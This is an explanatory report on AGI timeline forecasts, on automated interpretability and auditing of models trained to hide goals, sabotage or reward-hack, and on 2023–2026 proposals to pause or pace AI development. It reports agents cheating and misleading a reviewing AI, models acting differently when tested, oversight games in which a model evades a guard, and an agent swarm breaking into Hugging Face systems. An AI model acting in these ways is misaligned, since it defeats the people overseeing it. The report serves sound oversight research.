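| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | None | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
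| FRI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

### Different definitions or different expectations?

Definitions explain some of the differences in the table. The two Metaculus dates could both be right even though they are four years apart, because the second milestone is harder and needs a capable robot. Christiano's forecast is close to the AI Futures Project's, but looks lower because superintelligence is a higher bar than TED-AI and his deadline is slightly earlier.

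The gap between the AI Futures Project and FRI's panels is much harder to explain in this way. Both describe AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all mental work. FRI's bar is lower because it asks for the 90th percentile instead of the top experts, but also higher because the AI must succeed in every such occupation. The panel's agreement might also lag behind the technology by a year or two, but these differences don't plausibly add up to twenty years.

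FRI's condition makes the gap wider than it appears in the table. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a similar or higher chance of arriving 22 years earlier.

The forecasts differ partly because FRI's panels and the Metaculus forecasters answered before METR's assessment came out. But Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030 even before he read the assessment, so he and FRI's median expert must also disagree about how AI will develop. They probably disagree about how far success at coding and mathematics carries over to other work and how much AI will speed up its own development.

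Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project forecast the same milestone, so their disagreement, though small, is also about what will happen. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed AI development and still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Other disagreements are about what happens after the capability exists. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately forecasts the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Someone who defines AGI by its effect on the job market could therefore give a date in the 2040s and still agree with him about the technology.

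The most alarming forecasts also come from a small circle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra, and that even within this community most people expect the extreme risks to be years away, not months. Christiano, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project were all responding to the same assessment, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

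### Good updating or a fragile method?

METR's finding fell in the top 4% of even the most aggressive forecast the AI Futures Project had made in August. Forecasters should change their minds when something they thought very unlikely happens. The project had also revised its dates in both directions over the previous two years, as one would expect from people following the evidence, since a forecaster whose dates always move the same way should have moved them further the first time.

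Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, offers a check on the size of the change. Kokotajlo's chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 was 23% in August. To raise it to 35%, the bottom of the group's November range, METR's finding would have to be 1.8 times as likely if TED-AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. To raise it to 65%, the finding would have to be 6.2 times as likely. If the finding had a 4% chance overall, the 6.2 ratio implies a chance of about 11% if TED-AI arrives by then and 2% if it doesn't, neither of which is absurd.

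But this assumes that METR measured the speed-up correctly. If a method like METR's also had a 5% chance, in either world, of finding such a speed-up by mistake, the finding would be only a little over twice as likely in the fast world as in the other. The 23% would then rise to about 40% instead of 65%. A 5% chance of error is not pessimistic, because METR's result depends heavily on its choice of method.

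The forecast also depends on Anthropic's total speed-up, which METR would not be surprised to find was only 1.3. AI's own contribution would then be about 1.2, the same as the group assumes for May. That would remove most of the surprise and much of the reason for moving the date. Using several methods does not fix this weakness, because most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic.

Mowshowitz criticises the sudden jump in forecasts for a different reason. He thinks the new dates are closer to the truth, but that forecasters should have moved towards them months ago, since METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. His argument depends on how far forecasters should have trusted the companies before anyone outside had looked at the data.

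The move towards earlier dates seems justified, since even a modest AI-driven speed-up makes the latest dates less likely. The earliest date, February 2027, has much weaker support because it comes from the rare simulated runs that matched METR's figure. The model had just failed to predict that figure, and Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why. In the median of these runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the public models' failure to design useful AI evaluations for METR. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but if they aren't, those runs match the speed-up by overestimating AI's research taste.

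## Can today's models help people understand stronger ones?

If the earliest forecasts are right, people have about a year to learn how to check systems that are better than them at AI research. They would want to know whether such a system has hidden aims, behaves differently during tests or sabotages its work. Nobody designs a model's inner workings by hand, so a company can't find the answers by reading its own code. Anthropic says models also have far more potential behaviours than its researchers can test manually.

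Many researchers hope that AI can do much of the checking. People would use a model they already trust to inspect a slightly stronger one, and once they trusted that one, use it to inspect the next. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the general problem, scalable oversight, as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In its experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did much better on difficult tasks than the model alone or people without it.

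Checking a model's answers may not reveal what produced them. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In automated interpretability, another AI model or a copy of the same one does part of that work.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

A neuron is a small component of a model that responds more strongly to some pieces of text than to others. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much weaker GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps:

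1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees passages of text, along with how strongly a neuron responded to each part, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to a text.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real responses.

Suppose the description is "names of cities", but the neuron responds only to French cities. The simulation would predict strong responses to both Paris and Tokyo, and the mistake about Tokyo would lower the score.

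OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, which means that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest responses. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

Stronger models wrote better explanations, so OpenAI expected its method to improve as AI did. But the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. As AI progresses, models therefore get better at explaining other models but also become harder to explain.

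Even a high score shows only that a description predicts when a neuron responds. OpenAI warned that such a description could fail on unfamiliar text, and that it doesn't explain what causes the neuron to respond or how the rest of the model uses the response. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts, which no short description can cover.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations down into a much larger set of features, which are often easier to interpret. A model can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system that uses language models to write the labels, and introduces five new ways to score them. Someone still has to work out which features matter for a particular question.

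### Models that read activations

A more direct approach is to ask one model what another model's activations mean. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run the model they want to study on a prompt and copy its activations into a second model, the oracle, along with an ordinary question such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle starts as a copy of the studied model or of the version it was built from. They train it on about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions a model had received or which words came just before the activations.

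The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. These are real improvements, since the oracles had not been trained on activations from models that keep secrets. But the oracle still missed the secret word about four times out of five, so its failure to find a secret doesn't show that a model has none.

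Activation oracles are often wrong, and they usually answer even when they have little basis for doing so. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have had further training.

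An oracle also answers only the questions people think to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two copies of the studied model. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error:

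error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the text and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt activation. If the text leaves out something important, the second copy should rebuild the activation less accurately. The researchers' autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

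The method can also pick up signs that a model is treating a situation as a test without saying so. This matters because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them and still be dangerous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if the explanation at any of those points referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26% on one set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations.

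These percentages don't measure how strongly the model "believes" anything. If each explanation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, checking 50 of them would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. The method also misses some awareness. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly written in its responses.

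Work on oracles has also continued. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle directly whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) evaluates an oracle that reads activations from every layer of a model instead of a single layer.

### Agents that carry out the audit

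Someone using a tool to read a model's activations still has to decide where to look. Auditing agents are AI systems that decide this themselves by questioning a model, forming hypotheses and testing them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three kinds that Anthropic researchers built in 2025. One held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models. Another wrote tests for behaviours that people specified, and 88% of its tests measured the intended behaviour.

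That 88% seems to conflict with METR's finding that none of the AI evaluations that models designed for it were useful. But Anthropic's researchers had already chosen what to measure, which may be the part of designing an evaluation that takes the most judgement.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and not to admit it. An auditing agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 investigations in all.

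With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised that to just over 50%. They used another AI model to write a wide variety of prompts and collected the answers, without looking inside the model being tested. Tools that examined activations helped mainly with the easier models, though there were exceptions. For one group of models, activation oracles raised the agent's success at finding a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%.

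The agent could submit up to ten guesses, and an investigation counted as a success if any was right. In a real audit, the auditors would need to do further work to tell which guesses to believe.

Tools that found good evidence on their own often helped the agent little. The agent might use a good tool only five or ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour without recognising its importance. Better agents may avoid some of these problems, which would make existing interpretability tools more useful.

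Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a larger benefit in a different test. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring system used to train it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Agents running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find the model's underlying motive with natural language autoencoders, without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible.

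That result depended on which layer of the model the researchers examined. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. When agents could search the part of the training data that described the flaws, a simple text search worked well and the autoencoders added nothing.

Companies also need to know whether these methods work on models that nobody has deliberately given a simple secret. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

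Later in 2026, after a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, but says that finding a model's most worrying behaviours before release is still difficult.

### Can AI do alignment research?

Once a problem is found, someone also has to be able to fix it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) observes that models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can do as much to speed up alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already used an agent to reduce problems such as flattery and political bias.

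In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safety training (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models with two to seven billion parameters, and shared their results. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip.

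For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who covered seven of the problems and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

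The comparison favored the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it. The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten of the chosen methods lowered the models' scores on this skill, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues accepted these drops because their test was too small to distinguish them from noise.

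The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often they reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

A smaller experiment more closely resembles one generation of models helping with the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the ECI. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate the improvement. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, a two-point gap is only about seven weeks of progress.

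The study provides little direct evidence about interpretation, because the agents changed how models behaved without having to explain why the models had behaved badly. Training could also teach a model to pass an audit without removing the cause of the problem.

Its main lesson for interpretability is that the agents did well because they had a score to improve and could easily try hundreds of ideas. Interpretability researchers seldom have such a score, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a frontier model's activations. Test models with planted secrets, such as those in *AuditBench*, could provide one. Agents could develop new tools and keep those that uncovered more of the secrets. But the agents might get better at finding planted secrets without getting better at finding the aims that a model develops in ordinary training.

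### When the examiner is weaker

Most of these successes involve an examiner at least as capable as the model it examines.

| Study | Examiner | Model examined | Examiner's relative ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | Much stronger |
| Karvonen and colleagues | A retrained copy | The original model and variants of it | About equal |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explanations | Two retrained copies | Claude Opus 4.6 | About equal |
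| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, audit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools | A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Stronger |
| Chen and colleagues, main study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Small open models | Much stronger |
| Chen and colleagues, smaller experiment | Claude Sonnet 5 | An early Claude Opus 4.8 | Slightly weaker |

None of these studies shows that a weaker model can interpret the internals of a clearly stronger one. The study in the last row is the only one in which a weaker model worked on a stronger one, and the weaker model created training data rather than explaining activations.

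Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a gap in ability affects oversight. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". In one, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. The others were a debate in front of a judge, a simulated escape from an AI company, and the party game Mafia.

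The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G and H are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings at that game. The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal and 9% of the time if the Houdini is 400 points ahead. Each model also has a general rating, based on people's votes between different models' answers. The study estimates how much a higher general rating improves a model's play on each side of each game.

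People could try to bridge a large gap with a chain of intermediate models, each checking the next. Each check is then easier, but all of them have to succeed. The table applies the formula to a target 500 points stronger than the first examiner, assuming skill at the game rises point for point with general ability.

| Number of checks | If the examiner catches an equally able model 76% of the time | If it does so 91% of the time |
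|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 36% |
| 2 | 18% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 47% |

A chain helps much more when detection is easier for the examiner than evasion is for the model being examined. Even then, the chain in this example fails about half the time.

Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the chance of success was 9.4% in the escape game, 10.0% for malicious code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in the debate. A debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is only slightly above chance. Success generally fell further at larger gaps.

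These numbers are not forecasts for real AI systems. The researchers told the models to deceive, the games were simple, and votes between chatbot answers are an imperfect measure of ability. In the code game, stronger models won more often because more of their malicious functions worked, not because they hid them any better.

The Guards also had to judge from what the other player said or wrote. A Guard that could read the Houdini's activations would have evidence that is probably harder to fake. Interpretability might therefore improve the Guards' odds, but the study did not measure by how much.

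Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders avoid the capability gap in another way, by using a copy of a model to examine that model. This seems to help, since Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could. But people who don't yet trust a new model have little reason to trust a copy of it. They may have to choose between an older interpreter that they trust more and a newer one that explains the model better.

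### Explanations can be plausible and false

Fluent text can make an interpretation look more reliable than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations they studied contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. An explanation might correctly identify the subject as a historical dynasty but name a king who doesn't appear in the text.

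Oracles have a similar problem, because the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up answer about memorable brand names.

The best reply is that people can use explanations as leads and check them by other means. The explanations of the Russian answers led researchers to faulty data that they could read for themselves. In another test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and converted the difference back into activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended. That would be hard to account for if the explanation had nothing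 to do with how the model chose its words.

Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were also more reliable. However, the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which they could check against the text. They can't check a claim about what a model intends in the same way. The methods are already useful for finding problems, but they provide much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because they may miss a problem that exists.

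### Can people trust the interpreter?

An interpreter might also mislead people systematically. For instance, the autoencoder's two copies could develop a private code, so that harmless-looking text from one carried information only the other could use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the exact wording had contained a code, these changes should have made the activations much harder to rebuild, but they made little difference.

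Even a copy of a dishonest model may give honest explanations, because it sees a single activation rather than the whole conversation, and training rewards it for including whatever helps to rebuild that activation. A false account should usually make rebuilding harder. But the researchers think that enough training would probably turn the explanations into a code. The tests so far have also involved models with no known reason to deceive the interpreter.

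The danger grows if companies use interpretations as a training target. Dubach worries that if a company rewarded a model for activations that looked harmless when decoded, the model would learn to satisfy the decoder. The company would then lose its means of checking whether the training had worked. It can reduce this risk by reserving some tools for audits.

A similar problem affects automated researchers. Chen and colleagues chose problems with objective tests partly because such tests make an AI's mistakes easier to catch. In interpretability, where people often have to judge whether an explanation is convincing, a careless or dishonest AI researcher could do more damage before anyone noticed. The 2.4% rate of cheating is therefore only mildly reassuring, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

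### The same automation speeds up capabilities

Any AI that can do interpretability research can probably also do much of the research that makes models more capable. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, people will understand each new model about as well as before but have half as long to act on what they learn.

Chen and colleagues expect that alignment research may fall behind AI capabilities. Their agents could test a fix in half an hour, but some failures may show up only after a model has worked by itself for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them. Companies can often find out sooner whether a model has become better at coding or mathematics. Alignment research would then keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities.

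On the other hand, a company can decide how to divide its AI labour between kinds of work. An automated alignment researcher costs roughly $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A company that wanted far more alignment research could buy it without finding thousands of specialists. Outsiders can't tell how much companies are doing this, because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

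Abundant AI labour also doesn't remove the need for human judgement. Suppose a company releases a new model every 24 weeks and takes 12 weeks to inspect each one. AI can speed up eight of those weeks, but people need the other four to examine the evidence and decide what to do. If AI does its part four times as fast, the inspection takes six weeks. Development could then double in speed, with a new model every 12 weeks, and inspection would still take half the time between releases. But if development became eight times as fast, a new model would arrive every three weeks, and people could not finish inspecting one before the next arrived, even if AI did its part instantly.

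### What the forecasts imply for the gap

About three years passed between OpenAI's study of GPT-2 and Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects without a deliberate slowdown, interpretability researchers have less than half that time to make their next advance. People would probably have to rely on tools much like today's, which miss many planted secrets. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, researchers have almost 24 years to make further advances and find out which methods fail.

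Faster progress can also widen the gap between an examiner and the model it examines. At 14 ECI points a year, a company that inspects a new model every four months faces a gap of just under five points. At twice that rate, the gap is more than nine points. The one experiment in which a weaker model worked on a stronger one covered a gap of two points. The company could keep the gap small by inspecting more often, but it would then have to finish each inspection faster or delay development.

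The arrival date of superhuman AI and the speed of takeoff create different problems for people trying to understand these systems. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027 but takeoff is slow, people will start with weak tools but can improve them on systems only slightly stronger than the ones they already understand. With arrival in 2045 and a takeoff lasting a few months, they may have excellent tools but little time to check whether those tools still work on each new system.

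In a fast takeoff, the AI systems that people were trying to understand would also have to do much of the interpretability research. The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast fits 19 years of human research on AI capabilities into about three and a half months. Even if interpretability sped up as much, nobody could read 19 years of results in that time, so people would have to rely on AI systems to choose which results they saw.

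## What have proposals to pause asked for, and which forecasts do they rest on?

Some people want to slow AI development to give safety researchers more time. A pause stops a defined kind of development for a time, while pacing deliberately slows it. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and, later, the heads of leading AI companies have proposed one or the other. The proposals differ on what should stop, for how long, who should enforce it, and what should start and end it. They also rest on different forecasts, and some would still make sense if their forecasts were wrong.

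### The first calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories wanted developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. No leading developer stopped. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, an article in Wired, reported that hundreds of AI experts, entrepreneurs and scientists signed. They were worried about lost jobs and misinformation as well as more distant dangers.

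The six-month length of the pause proposed in 2023 did not come from a forecast. A pause that short would have achieved little if dangerous systems were decades away, and it might not have been enough if they were a year away. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody could have used the time well, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

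In 2025 the institute published a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The proposal doesn't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. If it is fifty years away, a ban would do little harm for most of that time. But somebody would have to decide which training runs came too close to superintelligence, and that would be much harder in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

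### Building the brakes first

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI able to build its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Fortune reported that the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced labs in more than one country agreed to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic gave few details, but Scientific American notes that the company loosely modelled its proposal on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and wanted a credible way to show that the labs had slowed down.

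On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures at first, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei, Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Their aim, as quoted by Reece (2026), was to have "the option to buy time". As The Decoder points out, they did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

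The signatories relied on the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If automation comes ten years later than the companies believe, governments will have built their tools early, which would waste some money but hold up no research. Automation arriving before the tools are ready would do more harm, because governments couldn't use them, and the signatories didn't say what companies should do in that case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that company leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but none felt able to slow down alone.

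*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists policies for preparing early. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r, the returns to research, stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed it.

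Their first request is that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour. This request is sensible even if the forecast is wrong, because the reports are one of the best ways to find that out. The spending data, for example, would improve estimates of r.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare stronger measures, such as limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period and ways to halt particular research workloads in data centres. Because using these measures would be harmful if no intelligence explosion were coming, they treat preparing them and using them as separate decisions. They also warn that a government could abuse the measures to slow every company except one it favours.

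### An extra year or two

Amodei went further in September 2026 by calling for companies to slow down now. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

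He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want training to stop. If this slower pace gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Because laws take time, Amodei also wants companies to begin voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

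The closer the critical level is, the more companies would have to slow down to delay reaching it by a year. If they would reach it in T years at full speed, they would have to work at T/(T + 1) of that speed.

| Time to the critical level at full speed | Speed that gains one extra year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 2 years | 67% |
| 24 years | 96% |

In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year. Both scenarios are close to the second row. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so if companies do slow down and neither system arrives in 2027, that won't show that the forecasters were wrong.

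The last row is roughly the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast of 2050. On that timeline, a slowdown now would be easy but mostly wasted because researchers would be studying systems too unlike the dangerous ones, which is Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter. His plan therefore depends on short timelines much more than the July letter does. The outside evaluators depend on them least, because the Hugging Face attack involved models that already existed and better supervision would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

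Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give evaluators similar access, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to the Financial Express's *We must slow the pace*. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that companies have since given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Waiting periods and ceilings

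On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a more specific proposal. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and that a regulator could block the release of a model it considered too dangerous.

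Under the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan site's account of the essay and its critics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could also get longer.

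A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes for one improved system to help produce the next. Even if training took no time, there could be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

This makes the rule depend unusually little on an accurate forecast. If a new generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 8%. If AI shortens a generation to one month, the same wait lengthens it by almost half, and a 90-day wait makes it four times as long. The rule therefore slows development most if the forecasts of an explosion are right. Its weak point is the phrase "advances the frontier", because a company that could decide which of its models qualified could avoid many of the waits.

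The mathematician Olle Häggström wants AI companies to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the capability level he fears. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 12 weeks, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. On the same assumption, legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. That is about the extra time Amodei asked for in September, but Congress hasn't passed the necessary law.

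In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The limits could rise as the safeguards improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

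OpenAI suggests measuring models partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies can measure perplexity precisely, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss that gain, so the other evaluations OpenAI wants alongside it would be very important.

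A ceiling on capabilities can be set without forecasting when AI will reach it, because if AI improves slowly, companies have longer to prepare for each threshold. But setting the ceiling requires a good forecast of which capabilities are dangerous, and the approach depends on companies being able to measure a model's abilities before those abilities cause harm.

| Proposal | What stops or slows | For how long | Who enforces it | What starts it | What ends it |
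|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or else governments | The letter itself | A date |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Whoever imposes the ban | The ban | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development | Not specified | Labs in several countries, with verification | Agreement to stop together | Not specified |
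| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | An international effort | A later decision | A later decision |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The growth of capabilities | Ideally long enough to gain a year or two | Companies, then governments | Recent acceleration and incidents | Safety work catching up |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Nothing yet, possibly growth in automated research | Depends on the evidence | Governments | Evidence of risk | Adequate safety measures |
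| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new model in capabilities research | 14 days now, 60–90 proposed | Anthropic, then the law | Each new frontier model | Time, unless an agency extends it |
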